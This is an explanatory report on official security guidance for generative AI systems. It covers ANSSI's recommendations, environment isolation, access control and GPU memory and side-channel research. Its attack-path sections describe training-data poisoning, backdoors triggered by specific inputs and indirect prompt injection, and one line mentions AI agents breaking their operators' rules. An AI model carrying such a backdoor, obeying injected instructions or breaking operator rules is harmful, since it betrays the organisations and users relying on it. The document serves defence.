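# Security requirements for generative AI systems, from training to production

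## What is a generative AI system, and where can it be attacked?

A generative AI system is software that produces text, images or other content using a model, a neural network trained on a large body of examples. Common kinds include chatbots, document summarisers and programming assistants. Many organisations connect these systems to their own documents, mail and business software, so an attacker who gains control of one may read confidential files, change what the system tells its users or move on to other machines. Since 2023, national cybersecurity agencies have published measures against these attacks, covering every stage from the choice of training data to daily use.

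*Security recommendations for a generative AI system* (2024), published by ANSSI, the French national cybersecurity agency, gives 35 recommendations, numbered R1 to R35. The guide is for public and private organisations that use large language models, the models behind text-generating systems. ANSSI wrote it with four uses in mind: summarising documents, finding information or generating text from a collection of documents, running a chatbot, and generating source code. It covers only the security of the system's architecture, not the accuracy or speed of answers, ethics, privacy or intellectual property. It also excludes the quality of data for business purposes, but does cover protecting training data against tampering and theft.

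### The parts of a system

One example of a generative AI system is an internal assistant that answers employees' questions from a company's contracts, manuals and meeting minutes. Its central component is the model, which ANSSI defines as a neural network together with its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Most parameters set how strongly one artificial neuron acts on another, but people commonly call all the learned parameters "weights". The company or its supplier keeps the weights in files, which an intruder can copy, alter or steal.

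Companies usually make such a model useful for their business in two ways. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a smaller, chosen set of data, which changes its weights. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) leaves the weights unchanged. When a user asks a question, the software fetches relevant documents and gives them to the model with the question.

Suppose the assistant uses RAG, and an employee asks when the contract with the cleaning firm ends. An input filter blocks the question if it looks malicious or is unrelated to the company's work. Otherwise, the assistant searches its document database. This is usually a vector database, which indexes the documents as vectors, lists of numbers that software compares to find related texts. The assistant adds the best-matching passages to the question and sends the combined text to the model. The model writes an answer, and an output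 filter checks it for sensitive information before the employee sees it.

Plugins connect the assistant to other software. With a mail plugin, the same employee could have it email the cleaning firm to ask for a renewal offer. Logs record what happened. ANSSI wants them to keep the employee's question separate from the text the model received, because the software adds passages and formatting to the question, and an investigator needs both versions.

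The generative AI system consists of the interface, database, filters, plugins, logs and model, so a company can buy a sound model and still run an unsafe system. ANSSI's architecture is an illustration, and a real system may lack some of these parts or arrange them in another order.

### Three phases and four stages

ANSSI divides the life of a system into three phases. In the training phase, developers train, fine-tune or retrain a model on selected data. In the deployment phase, they integrate the trained model into the system, test it and release it. In the production phase, sometimes called inference, users query the released system. The phases form a cycle because developers who retrain a model have to integrate and test it again. When they retrain, they very often redo only the fine-tuning or the alignment, the step that adjusts a model's answers to what people want.

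Each phase involves different people and often a different environment. For the company assistant, data specialists might train the model in a public cloud, while administrators integrate it on the company's servers, where several hundred employees use it. ANSSI accepts such a split but wants suitable protection in each environment.

A different division appears in NCSC and CISA's *Guidelines for secure AI system development*, which the UK's National Cyber Security Centre and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published in November 2023 with 21 partner bodies, ANSSI among them. It has four stages:

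- Secure design covers staff awareness, an analysis of threats, and the choice between training a new model, adapting an existing one and calling somebody else's over the network.
- Secure development covers suppliers, documentation, and the tracking and protection of models, data and prompts.
- Secure deployment covers infrastructure, protection of the model, plans for incidents, and security tests before release.
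- Secure operation and maintenance covers monitoring, logging, updates and the sharing of lessons with others.

Operation closely matches ANSSI's production phase, but the other stages fit less well. ANSSI has no design phase and puts the equivalent work into general recommendations to follow before any training. Development in the four-stage scheme means building the whole system, whereas ANSSI's training phase concerns the model and its data. The guides also put some similar measures under different stages. NCSC and CISA tell developers to compute cryptographic hashes of model files as soon as training ends (a hash is a short value computed from a file, which in practice changes if the file changes), but list this under deployment. ANSSI lists its own check on the integrity of model files, R20, under training. An organisation that follows both guides should match them measure by measure,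 because the stage names are misleading.

### Families of attack

ANSSI sorts attacks specific to AI into three families, which it takes from CNIL, the French data protection authority. Manipulation means sending malicious queries to a system in production to make it give unexpected answers, take dangerous actions or stop serving its users. Infection happens during training, when the attacker alters the training data or inserts a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that the model shows only when its input contains a particular trigger. Exfiltration means stealing information from a system in production, such as training data, users' questions or the model's weights.

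ANSSI's *Building trust in AI through a cyber risk-based approach* (2025), a risk analysis co-signed by agencies from 18 other countries, uses the terms poisoning, extraction and evasion for much the same attacks. Poisoning includes changes to training data (data poisoning) and to a model's parameters (a form of model poisoning). Evasion is any alteration of input data that changes how the system works. This is broader than ANSSI's 2024 term "malicious queries", which matters for a system that reads documents, because the harmful text can come from a document rather than from the person asking the question.

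### Six attack paths

ANSSI describes six examples of how an attacker might get in, alongside the families. The wording of each example indicates its phase.

Two of these attacks concern the training phase. In one, the attacker uses access to a data source to poison the training data, so that a specific query triggers a malicious action months later in production. If the company fine-tunes its assistant on old support tickets, anyone who can write to the ticket archive could try this. In the other, the attacker enters the development environment and inserts a backdoor by changing the model's parameters directly or the configuration of another component. Inspecting the training data would not reveal this change, because the data stays clean. A tampered configuration could also enter later, during integration, so the boundary between phases is not sharp here.

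The deployment phase has one attack path, through an outside service that a company may use to test its system before release. An attacker who controls that service can return a misleading or malicious result to the integration chain, the automated steps that build and release the software. A defective version of the assistant might then be released with a passing test result.

In production, the most obvious way to attack the system is through its query interface. An attacker can craft questions to extract training data or other users' queries, or send requests designed to make the service unavailable.

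The next path does not require access to the assistant's interface. The attacker controls an external resource that the assistant consults and plants a malicious response there, such as a link to a hostile website. The model then includes it in its answer, so an employee who asked an innocent question receives the link from a tool the company told them to trust. When the planted text contains instructions that the model follows, the attack is an indirect prompt injection. Prompt injection in general is text in a model's input that makes it follow an attacker's instructions. In its 2025 analysis, ANSSI warns that such an attack could extract sensitive information or execute commands remotely, and that the danger grows when the system is connected to industrial equipment. In a separate guide of November 2026, *Recommandations de sécurité pour un système d'IA générative à enrichissement contextuel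 (RAG)*, ANSSI notes that attacks on the components of RAG systems are public and that attackers have already exploited some of them.

The last path goes through a plugin. In ANSSI's example, an attacker gains access to the plugin and adds malicious code to the body of an email that the assistant has written. The risk has grown since 2024 because assistants now do more. LeMagIT's *Les risques de l'IA agentique autonome vus par l'Anssi* describes office agents, in use since early 2026, that run commands, read files and manage calendars. Their plugins run with the same rights as the host application. CERT-FR, ANSSI's incident-response centre, advised organisations not to put these products into production while they remained unproven.

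ANSSI's three attack families don't cover all six paths. Infection belongs to training and the other two belong to production, so no family includes the false test result. Copying the weights from a server in the training environment isn't covered either, because ANSSI defines exfiltration as theft from a system in production. The families are useful as vocabulary, but a security team that used them as its checklist would miss the deployment phase.

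### What needs protecting

ANSSI names four security needs that these attacks threaten.

Confidentiality means keeping sensitive data from leaking, including training sets, users' questions, model weights, and the internal documents in the database. ANSSI regards a leak of the organisation's sensitive data as a threat in every use of generative AI. The weights need protection both because they are valuable property and because an attacker who knows them can prepare better attacks of other kinds.

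Integrity means that nobody can change the system's behaviour without authority. An attacker may target the parameters, the training data, a script, a software library or the settings of a service. Availability requires protection against denial of service and against requests intended to degrade performance.

Traceability is the ability to reconstruct what the system did, hold someone accountable for it, and find out which criteria led to a given result. NCSC and CISA say that systems should function as intended, be available when needed and not reveal sensitive data. These aims match the other three needs, and logging is treated as one of the tasks of operating the system. ANSSI ranks traceability with the other three, which makes sense for generative AI because most language models can answer the same question differently on different occasions. An investigator may therefore be unable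 to reproduce an incident by asking again and have to rely on the record.

A failure in one system can also spread. The consequences ANSSI lists include damage to a public service's reputation, sabotage of business software through vulnerable AI-generated code, and lateral movement, in which an attacker moves from one compromised system to others connected to it. An assistant that can read the contract archive and send mail is a good starting point for lateral movement.

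### An ordinary application first

ANSSI regards a generative AI system as "at first a standard business application". The company should give the assistant the same baseline security as its payroll or accounting software, as set out in ANSSI's general guide on IT hygiene, and then add measures specific to AI.

The attack paths support this order. Five of the six begin with access to a data source, a development environment, a test service, an outside resource or a plugin, rather than the query box. Controlled accounts, prompt updates and separated networks hinder most of those attackers, whatever they intend to do to the model. In the 2025 analysis, ANSSI and its partners add that AI systems face the same threats as any other information system. They call the compromise of the hosting infrastructure a plausible and critical route of attack, but say that poisoning a training database takes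 an attacker significant effort. These are the judgements of experienced agencies, and neither document contains incident counts showing how often each route occurs.

The baseline has gaps because of how a model works. Training data shapes a model's behaviour, so a person who changes the data changes that behaviour without editing any code. A model may also reveal its training data by producing answers close to it, which ANSSI calls regurgitation. An attacker can target an assistant through a web page it happens to read, without breaking into any system. ANSSI's *Artificial intelligence (AI)* page states that AI systems have vulnerabilities, like all information systems, and also specific ones to which security doctrine must adapt.

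### R1 and R2: every phase, and before training

ANSSI's first recommendation, R1, is that organisations identify and apply security measures in each of the three phases. The choice of measures and who applies them depend heavily on how the organisation shares responsibility with its suppliers. If the company runs its assistant on a model hosted by a supplier, the supplier has to secure the training, while the company remains responsible for its documents, plugins and employees' accounts. R1 also covers connections with other software inside and outside the organisation.

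R2 is a risk analysis, which ANSSI wants before the training phase begins. It suggests a method it publishes itself, EBIOS Risk Manager, and lists five matters that the analysis must address:

- What is linked to the model? The organisation should map third-party libraries, data sources and connected applications.
- Which parts of the system will process the organisation's data, and in particular the data in users' queries?
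- Who is responsible for what in each phase, and which tasks go to subcontractors?
- What would follow, directly and indirectly, from an incorrect or malicious response?
- How secure is the training data?

For the company assistant, the question about responses is probably the most revealing. A wrong answer about a contract's end date makes the company miss a renewal. If a plugin passes the same answer to the purchasing system, the system could cancel a supplier before anyone has read the answer.

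The timing matters because some decisions are hard to reverse. A document database can enforce access rights, so that only the legal department can retrieve legal files. ANSSI points out that this control is impossible for data used to train a neural network. A company that fine-tunes a model on its legal files and later decides to restrict access to them would have to retrain the model without them.

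R2 assumes that there will be an AI system, whereas NCSC and CISA want the organisation to establish first that AI is the most appropriate way to do the job. R2 also sets no threshold above which a risk is too high. ANSSI comes closest to setting one when it discusses models from untrusted suppliers, who could train a model to misbehave on a particular query. It suggests auditing such models or keeping them out of critical applications.

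Missing information is a harder problem, because a customer cannot map training data that its supplier does not disclose. NCSC and CISA acknowledge that users of AI components typically lack the visibility and expertise to assess the risks, so they say the component's provider should take responsibility for security further down the supply chain. In practice, a company buying a model will complete part of R2 from what the supplier chooses to tell it, and should record which answers it could not verify.

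### The main documents

ANSSI's guide was still in its first version in late August 2026, when the agency's catalogue page showed no edition newer than the original of 29 April 2024. The agency has supplemented it with the later RAG guide, which covers the kind of assistant described above, and *Sécuriser un système IA agentique*, a short guide to systems that act through tools. The 2025 analysis lists work by the German agency BSI as further reading.

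US agencies have published on narrower subjects. SC Media's *AI data security best practices outlined by CISA and partners* summarises guidance on protecting the data that AI systems use. Mondaq's *NIST Issues Preliminary Draft Of Cyber AI Profile* reports that the standards institute NIST is preparing a profile that applies its general Cybersecurity Framework to AI. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* describes the newest US document, which concerns AI agents that break their operator's rules without instructions from an attacker or the operator. This danger is outside ANSSI's six paths.

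| Document | Issuer | Date | Audience | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guidelines for secure AI system development | NCSC, CISA and 21 partner bodies | November 2023 | Providers of AI systems | Advice |
| Security recommendations for a generative AI system | ANSSI | 29 April 2024 | Developers, administrators, IT and security managers, users | Advice, version 1.0 |
| Generative AI Models: Opportunities and Risks for Industry and Authorities | BSI | 2025 | Industry and public authorities | Advice |
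| Building trust in AI through a cyber risk-based approach | ANSSI and agencies from 18 other countries | February 2025 | Users, operators, developers, policy-makers | Joint risk analysis and advice |
| Guidance on AI data security | CISA, NSA, FBI and partners | May 2025 | Organisations using AI, especially government and critical infrastructure | Advice |
| Cyber AI Profile (IR 8596) | NIST | 16 December 2025 | Organisations adopting AI | Preliminary draft |
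| Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation | NIST, NSA and CISA | 16 October 2026 | Organisations training or evaluating AI agents | Voluntary |
| Sécuriser un système IA agentique | ANSSI | 30 October 2026 | Mainly security professionals | Advice |
| Recommandations de sécurité pour un système d'IA générative (RAG) | ANSSI | 17 November 2026 | Organisations running RAG systems | Advice |

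These documents are advice, even where they use the word "must". ANSSI provides its recommendations "as is" and tells readers to have their own administrators or security managers validate them first. Binding requirements come from laws, contracts and other rules, such as the government circular on cloud hosting that French public administrations have to follow. NCSC and CISA cover all machine learning but exclude systems that run on hand-written rules, while ANSSI covers generative systems that contain a language model.

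Readers searching for US federal guidance on AI also need to know the term "super intelligence" ("SI"). On 29 September 2026 President Trump ordered executive agencies to use it in place of "artificial intelligence" ("AI"). According to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*, the new term covers the same technologies as the existing legal definition of AI, and agencies need not revise older documents. Office names have changed too. The NSA took part in the May 2025 data guidance through its Artificial Intelligence Security Center and, as ExecutiveGov reports, in the October 2026 practices through its Super Intelligence Security Center.

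## How should training, deployment and production be kept apart?

The data specialist who fine-tunes the company assistant needs the training files but has no reason to log in to the server that answers employees' questions. In R12, ANSSI recommends giving each phase its own technical environment, with separate networks, machines, storage and accounts. This is meant to hinder lateral movement, so that an intruder in one environment has to break in again to reach the next.

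### The four layers of R12

In R12, ANSSI writes that isolation "may involve" four layers, but it neither ranks them nor says how many are enough. We can see what each layer does by imagining that it is missing and that an attacker already controls the assistant's training environment, perhaps through a malicious software library.

Each environment should have its own network, separated physically or logically from the others. Physical separation means separate cables and switches, while logical separation uses switch and firewall settings to keep traffic apart on shared equipment. Without this separation, an attacker on the training machines can connect to the production servers, including the document database and the mail plugin, and try known weaknesses against each. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026) advises limiting network access during the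 training and evaluation of AI agents, where possible to a fixed list of approved destinations.

Separation at the system layer means using separate physical servers or separate hypervisors (software that lets one server run several virtual machines). If training and production share a hypervisor, an attacker who breaks out of the training machine into the hypervisor can read the production machine's memory, including employees' questions. The attacker could also use so much computing power that the assistant stops answering.

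For storage, ANSSI wants separate hardware or dedicated disks. As a minimum, it accepts logical segmentation, such as separate volumes with separate access rights on the same disks. Without this separation, an attacker who never logs in to production could still replace the model file that the production server loads at its next restart. They could also read the logs, which contain users' questions.

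Finally, each environment should have its own user and administrator accounts and its own credentials. A key that works in both environments removes much of the protection the other three layers provide, because an attacker who obtains it can enter production the same way its administrators do. A fine-tuning script that contains a key to the whole company's file storage is enough to create this problem.

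Attackers can also come in through production, which has the most users. Someone who takes over the assistant's server should not be able to reach the raw support tickets used in the last fine-tuning run. ANSSI also wants the development environment, including the training machines, to be as secure as production.

### Separating the AI system from other software

R12 separates the phases of one AI system from each other. R28 separates the AI system from the organisation's other applications, so that an attacker who compromises the system doesn't get a direct route to, for example, the payroll software.

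A company can follow one recommendation and miss the other. It might have three separate environments but run the production assistant in the same network zone as payroll, or it might isolate all its AI work from its other systems but let training and production share everything inside that zone. R28 is the easier of the two to meet, because ANSSI asks only for dedicated logical zones and lets the need depend on the system's use and importance. R28 reduces the number of routes out of the AI system, but the company still has to control those that remain, such as the one a plugin needs to send mail.

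*Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), by the NSA, CISA, FBI and agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, also focuses mainly on the boundary around the AI system. It is for organisations that run other developers' AI systems on their own premises or in a private cloud, so the agencies have no reason to divide the work into ANSSI's three environments. They recommend protecting the boundary between the AI system and the rest of the IT environment, and running models inside hardened virtual machines or containers (a container separates an application from others on the same operating system).

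NSA, CISA, FBI and others go further than ANSSI on protecting model weights. They tell organisations to "aggressively isolate" the weights, for example by keeping them in a protected vault or a separate enclave with very restricted access, or by using a hardware security module, a device built to protect cryptographic keys. ANSSI asks for specific protection when an organisation wants to keep its own model confidential and stores it in an untrusted environment. The US-led guide probably goes further because it is aimed especially at high-value systems under serious threat, where an attacker might target the weights.

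### Moving a model into production

Separate environments still need a route between them, because the trained model has to reach its users. Neither ANSSI nor the US-led group sets out the transfer as one procedure, but a company can put their measures together in this order:

1. **Export.** The training team copies the weights, settings and necessary scripts to a transfer area. The training data and the environment's passwords stay behind. If the training machines can only write to this area and the deployment machines can only read from it, neither side needs an account on the other.
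2. **Integrity check.** The deployment team computes the hash of the files and compares it with the value recorded at export. NSA, CISA, FBI and others recommend a hash and an encrypted copy of every release. They also want the keys kept away from the encrypted copies, so that an intruder cannot find both in one place.
3. **Testing.** The same agencies warn against running a new model straight away in the organisation's normal environment. Staff should first inspect it in a secure development zone, using scanners for malicious code where the organisation has approved some. Security tests and tests of the answers follow. A new version of an existing model needs the full evaluation again.
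4. **Approval.** Someone with the authority to refuse decides on the release. ANSSI wants approval for privileged operations and gives examples such as retraining, changing a dataset or connecting a new application. The list is open-ended and does not name the release of a model, so an organisation should add it.
5. **Release.** The deployment chain installs the approved files in production. The previous version stays available, because the US-led group wants organisations to be able to return quickly to the last state known to be good.

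For the last step, ANSSI's R22 recommends releasing AI systems from an administration network, using dedicated and hardened workstations. The deployment chain must be able to write to production, so whoever controls it can install any model there. If a developer could start a release from the laptop they use for mail and web browsing, one successful phishing message might be enough for an attacker to deploy a tampered model to every employee.

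A false result from an outside test service, one of ANSSI's six attack paths, could also lead a company to approve a defective model. A company that uses such a service should run at least one check of its own before approval.

A more basic weakness in the procedure is that an attacker who controls the training environment can put a backdoor in the model before anyone computes the hash. The hash will still match, because it only shows that the files have not changed since export. The model then enters production by the approved route, and the tests may miss the backdoor because they don't contain its trigger. R12 can keep this attacker off the production servers, but it can't make a model from a compromised environment trustworthy.

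ANSSI advises against retraining a model in production, so a company that wants to retrain one on employees' questions has to move those questions to the training environment. They may contain confidential information or text that an attacker wrote to corrupt the model. The company needs to select and check the questions before moving them, and the retrained model has to go through all five steps again.

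### Choosing where to host each phase

Under R11, the host for each phase must meet the project's security needs, especially for confidentiality and integrity. ANSSI is strictest about training and wants the training data protected in storage, in transit and during processing.

ANSSI treats a model as having the same sensitivity as the data used to train it, so the finished model needs a secure host just as the training data does. If the company fine-tunes its assistant on confidential contracts, the new weights are as confidential as the contracts, and so is every copy on a production server or in a backup. With RAG, the contracts stay in the document database, which the company can protect more strongly than the model.

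A company that hires a provider for training should check how the provider encrypts the data, protects the keys and isolates the training machines from those of other customers. ANSSI also mentions secure deletion when the provider reassigns the hardware, a step that is easy to forget because it matters only after the project has ended.

R14 deals with public clouds, hosting services that several customers share over the Internet. ANSSI recommends a provider with its SecNumCloud qualification if any one of three conditions holds:

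- the system processes sensitive data;
- the system has a critical impact on the business;
- the organisation does not trust the system's users.

The assistant that reads contracts meets the first condition. A chatbot on a public website meets the third even if it contains only published product manuals, because anyone can send it malicious queries. An internal tool that searches the same manuals for a few employees probably meets none, so ordinary cloud hosting could be adequate. R14 does not define "sensitive" or "critical", so an organisation decides what they cover through its risk analysis under R2. An organisation outside France can still use the three conditions to decide when it needs a more strictly controlled host.

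### Why ANSSI wants dedicated graphics processors

Graphics processors (GPUs) do most of the computing for large models. While the assistant answers a question, the GPU's memory holds the model's weights and the text in progress. R16 recommends reserving physical GPUs for the AI system, so that other business applications don't run on them. Several models can share a GPU if they have the same sensitivity and the same security requirements.

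For virtual machines, ANSSI wants hypervisors with GPU access to serve only the AI system. As a fallback, it accepts a hardware filter such as an IOMMU, a component that controls which memory a device can reach.

ANSSI justifies R16 by the risk of data leaks. Since it published the guide, researchers at the University of Toronto have found that a program on a shared GPU can damage somebody else's model, which is another reason for R16.

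*GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) was the first to show that a fault called Rowhammer can be used to attack a separate graphics card. Memory chips store each bit as an electrical charge, in cells arranged in rows. If a program accesses one row often and fast enough, charge leaks from cells in neighbouring rows until a bit flips from 0 to 1 or 1 to 0. Attacks on ordinary computer memory have used this fault for over a decade. The researchers attacked four sections of the memory on an NVIDIA A6000, a workstation card that cloud providers also rent out, and caused eight bit-flips.

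The researchers then alternated an attacking program and a victim program on the same card, as some cloud services do with different customers' programs. The attacker released a piece of memory that contained a weak bit, and the victim's software reused that memory for the weights of an image-recognition model. The researchers tried this 50 times for each of five models and reported the worst damage. The attempts took about 30 minutes per model.

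| Position of the flipped bit | Average accuracy before | Average accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Top bit of the exponent | 71.26% | 0.08% or 0.09%, depending on the flip |
| Lower-value bits of the number | 71.26% | 71.24% |

The bit's position matters because a 16-bit weight stores its scale in an exponent and its detailed value in other bits. Changing the exponent's top bit from 0 to 1 adds 16 to the exponent, which multiplies a typical small weight by 2<sup>16</sup>, or 65,536. Changing one weight this way was enough to ruin the model. The hash check on the model's file would still pass, because the attack changes only the copy in the GPU's memory.

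Lin and colleagues tested image models, so their figures don't show how a language model would behave. They found no bit-flips on two other cards, an A100 and an RTX 3080, and no damaging flips in models with 32-bit weights. They also switched off error-correcting code (ECC), a memory feature that repairs single flipped bits. Many operators leave it off because of the overhead, which on the A6000 was about 6.5% of the memory and a 3% to 10% slowdown in machine-learning programs.

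#### The later attacks

A dedicated GPU stops the GPUHammer attack as long as the attacker can't run programs inside the AI system. Two later studies give more reason to doubt ANSSI's fallback and ECC.

In *GPUBreach*, Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026) used bit-flips on the same type of card to change the tables that record which memory belongs to which program. An ordinary program could then read and write the whole GPU memory. The researchers used this access to steal cryptographic keys and the weights of a language model. They then took full control of the host computer, even with an IOMMU switched on, by corrupting data that the GPU's driver trusted.

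This weakens the case for the IOMMU fallback in R16 but doesn't show that the fallback fails. Lin and colleagues attacked cards connected directly to the host, with ECC off, and did not study the technologies that divide a server GPU between virtual machines. But if a company runs training and production in two containers on a machine with this setup, a malicious library in the training container could take over the host and, with it, the production container.

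In response, NVIDIA recommended switching on ECC. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) then introduced a more intense way of accessing the memory. With ECC off, this method caused between about 72,000 and 377,000 bit-flips per gigabyte on four NVIDIA GPU models, compared with 16 in the GPUHammer experiment. At that rate, two or three bits sometimes flip close together. ECC can detect a double flip but can't repair it, and it can miss a triple flip.

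On an A6000 with ECC on, they caused about one unrepairable error an hour, each of which made the GPU unusable until someone reset it. They also took control of the host. Finding suitable bits took four days, and the attack itself took less than two minutes. The evidence for the version that worked with the IOMMU also on is limited, because it relied on a single triple flip.

All four vulnerable cards use GDDR6 memory. Lin and colleagues found no flips on the other GPUs they tested, including large server GPUs with high-bandwidth memory and some newer GDDR6 cards. The danger is therefore greatest for workstation cards and the cloud machines that contain them. These are also the cards a small organisation is most likely to be able to afford. ECC is still worth having because it blocks the earlier attacks and slows the newest one, but it no longer justifies sharing one of these cards with a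 program the organisation doesn't trust.

### Side channels and encrypted traffic

A side channel is an unintended source of information, such as the time or electricity that a computer uses. R17 recommends ensuring that an AI system is not vulnerable to side-channel attacks. ANSSI gives the example of an attacker who reconstructs a model's answer, but does not say which protections to use. The US-led guide, also brief, recommends hardware protection against side channels for stored weights, and switching off communication functions that the hardware doesn't need.

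Encrypted traffic can be a side channel because most chatbots display an answer while the model is still generating it. The service sends tokens, which are words or parts of words, one by one or in small groups. TLS, the standard encryption for web traffic, hides the text but not its length, because each encrypted message is longer than the original by a fixed amount. Someone watching the network can therefore see the sizes of the messages and the pauses between them.

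In *Whisper Leak*, Microsoft researchers McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tested whether this sequence reveals what a user asked about. With a language model's help, they wrote 100 versions of a question on one sensitive topic, the legality of money laundering. They sent each version 100 times to 28 commercial models, along with up to 11,716 unrelated questions. They recorded the sizes and timing of the encrypted replies and trained classifiers to recognise the topic, holding out a fifth of the versions for testing.

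The researchers scored the classifiers with a single measure that combines how many target conversations a classifier finds and how few false alarms it raises, where 100% is perfect. The best classifier for each model scored between 71.2% and 100%. For 17 of the 28 models, the researchers projected that an observer could pick out 5% to 20% of the target conversations with no false alarms, even if only one conversation in about 10,000 concerned the topic.

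These last figures are extrapolated from a much smaller test, and McDonald and Bar Or advise caution. They studied single questions on one topic, and real traffic is more varied. But the attack improved with more training data, and an observer could collect several conversations from the same person.

The isolation measures in this section would not have stopped them. The observer only needs to see the network traffic between the user and the service, and doesn't need access to the GPU, the server or any account. An Internet provider can see this traffic, and someone on the same café Wi-Fi might too. Hosting the assistant internally would leave fewer possible observers, because employees' questions would not have to cross the public Internet.

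Otherwise the service has to change what it sends. McDonald and Bar Or tested three ways of doing this, here on GPT-4o mini, a model on which the protections worked less well than on many others:

| Protection | Classifier's score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| Adding random text to each message | 97.5% | 92.9% |
| Sending five tokens at a time | 98.2% | 94.8% |
| Mixing in fake messages | 98.1% | 93.3% |

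OpenAI and Microsoft added random text after receiving the researchers' report. The scores remain high, although the researchers think this probably makes the present attack impractical. Fake messages don't slow the answer but typically double or triple the traffic. Sending larger groups of tokens worked much better on most of the other models but made the display less smooth.

Isolation does help against some other side channels. McDonald and Bar Or describe earlier work by Zheng and colleagues, in which the attacker shares a server with other users. Such servers often save earlier work and reuse it when a similar question arrives. The attacker can find out what somebody else has asked by sending guesses and timing the replies. If a company has its own server, outsiders can't try this, but its employees still can. The risk analysis therefore needs to include R17 even after the company has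 followed R12, R16 and R28.

### What a small organisation can do

Neither ANSSI nor the US-led group estimates what separation costs. Three sets of servers, disks and network equipment would be too expensive for many small organisations, but R12 does not require them, and most layers can be separated more cheaply.

| Layer | Stronger separation | Cheaper version | What the environments still share |
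|---|---|---|---|
| Network | Own cables and switches | Logical networks with firewall rules between them | Network equipment and its settings |
| System | Own physical servers | Separate virtual machines | The hypervisor, which falls short of R12 |
| Storage | Own disks | Separate volumes and access rights | Disks and the software that manages them |
| Accounts | Separate accounts and credentials | No cheaper version needed | Possibly the same people |

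Separate accounts and credentials are the best place to start, since they need hardly any equipment and stop an intruder from reusing a stolen key in another environment. Separate logical networks and storage volumes come next. These depend on correct settings, and one careless firewall rule can reconnect two environments, so someone should test periodically that the training machines can't reach production.

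The system layer is the hardest to separate cheaply, especially with only one GPU server. R16 allows models of equal sensitivity to share the server, but R12 still calls for separate servers or hypervisors for training and production. The GPUBreach results are a good reason to follow R12 if the server has one of the vulnerable cards. A small company that fine-tunes its model twice a year could rent a separate machine for those few days and keep its own server for production. R11 requires the rented machine to be secure enough for the training data, and the company should ask whether other customers share the GPU and whether ECC is on.

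Physical separation makes most sense where a failure of the shared equipment would expose very sensitive data, or where the organisation has to run code it doesn't trust. A company that uses an assistant only to search published manuals can reasonably stop at separate accounts and logical networks, plus a controlled release procedure.

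## Who should have access to the data, the model and its controls?

Even with separate environments, an organization must still decide what each person may do inside them. Administrators and developers can change the company assistant, users can ask it questions, and anyone who reaches the model's files can copy the weights. These groups need different controls. For example, a login that keeps an employee off the training server doesn't limit what information that employee can get from the model's answers.

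### Administrators and developers

Under R10, the organisation defines which operations count as privileged, such as retraining or a change of host, and approves each one before it starts, because each can undo other protections. For example, a new connection might give the assistant access to the payroll database, and a change of host might put the weights on a server that other customers share.

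R10 doesn't specify who the approver should be. If the data specialist who asks to retrain the model can also approve the request, an attacker who takes over that account can do both, so a second person should approve it.

R22 requires dedicated workstations for releases. R10 requires them for all privileged operations, along with dedicated administrator accounts. An administrator therefore reads mail with one account and manages the assistant with another, on a different machine.

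Least privilege limits what each account can do. The data specialist needs to read the prepared training files and start training jobs, but not to edit the original records or delete logs. The administrator who restarts the production server doesn't need to read training files.

R10 also recommends temporary authentication tokens, which are strings of characters that a program presents instead of a password. The token for a six-hour training job can expire after eight hours, so someone who finds it in an old script a month later can't use it. An attacker who is on the machine during those eight hours could still use it. This is one reason R10 sets the same level of security for development as for production, since developers often work with the fine-tuning data in its most readable form.

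CNIL's *Ensuring the security of an AI system’s development* (2026) also recommends keeping a list of privileged users and logging every access, change, addition and deletion in the datasets. Software should analyse these logs in real time or, failing that, someone should review them regularly. In a small company, two people may hold all the privileges and approve each other's requests. The logs are then the main check on them, as long as neither can erase the logs.

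For very sensitive datasets, CNIL suggests separate encryption and accounts that exist only for the project. It warns that these measures can also show an intruder where the sensitive data is.

### Why a trained model can't enforce access rights

A model can't check a user's permissions for each training record the way a file server can for each file, because training doesn't store the records as separate entries. Each record changes many weights slightly, and the same weights also reflect all the other records. No part of the model contains only the finance director's salary, so the company can't restrict that information to the human resources (HR) department by locking part of the model.

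ANSSI therefore advises organisations to assume that anyone with access to a trained model could obtain its training data, so it gives the model the same sensitivity as the data. Under R18, an organisation should train a model only with data that the model's users may legitimately see. If different groups use the same model, its training data should be limited to what the group with the fewest rights may see. The company could still train a separate model on HR files and open it only to HR staff who may read all of them. For a service open to the public, ANSSI recommends training only on publicly available data.

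Under R7 and R8, the organisation makes these decisions as early as the design phase. R7 requires it to map all the datasets it will use in training, deployment and production, along with users' questions and the model's answers. Test data is easy to overlook, but it may contain real records that a tester copied to make a test realistic.

Under R8, the organisation decides which data to use for training and which to keep in a database, where it can manage access. It also decides when to retrain the model and on what data. ANSSI wants it to reconsider access rights at every retraining, because the training data may now include users' questions or new business documents.

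### An example with salary records

Suppose the company wants its assistant to answer questions about pay. It could fine-tune the model on the salary records, or keep them in a RAG database with role-based access control, which grants rights to roles such as "HR officer" or "team manager". In the second design, the software checks the employee's role before it fetches anything, so the model receives only records that the employee is allowed to see.

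| Person | Fine-tuned model | RAG with role-based access |
|---|---|---|
| HR officer | Potentially any record | All records |
| Team manager | Potentially any record | Records of their own team |
| Other employee | Potentially any record | Their own record |
| Someone who copies only the weights | Potentially any record | No salary records |

Attempts to extract a salary record from the fine-tuned model often fail, and the model may output a plausible but made-up figure instead. But the company can't predict which records will come out. The model also goes out of date with the next pay rise, whereas in the database the company only has to update an entry.

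RAG is clearly the better design for this purpose, but it can still leak salaries in several ways.

If the assistant searches the database with a single technical account that can read everything, employees' roles have no effect, because every query runs with the same rights. Telling the model to keep salaries secret is a poor substitute, since the records are already in its input and a cleverly worded question may get them out. The software has to pass on the employee's identity and apply the restrictions before the search returns any text. ANSSI cautions that this depends on the options the storage tools offer.

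Access rights to text in a vector database can be out of date. For example, indexing copies text from a payroll system into the database, but the original access rights may not come with it. A manager who changes teams in March could still see the old team's salaries in June. ANSSI suggests reviewing the access rights of third-party AI tools monthly, and the same interval would suit the vector database.

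Salaries appear in other documents, such as the minutes of a budget meeting, which might list names and pay. If every manager can open the minutes, the assistant will show those salaries to every manager.

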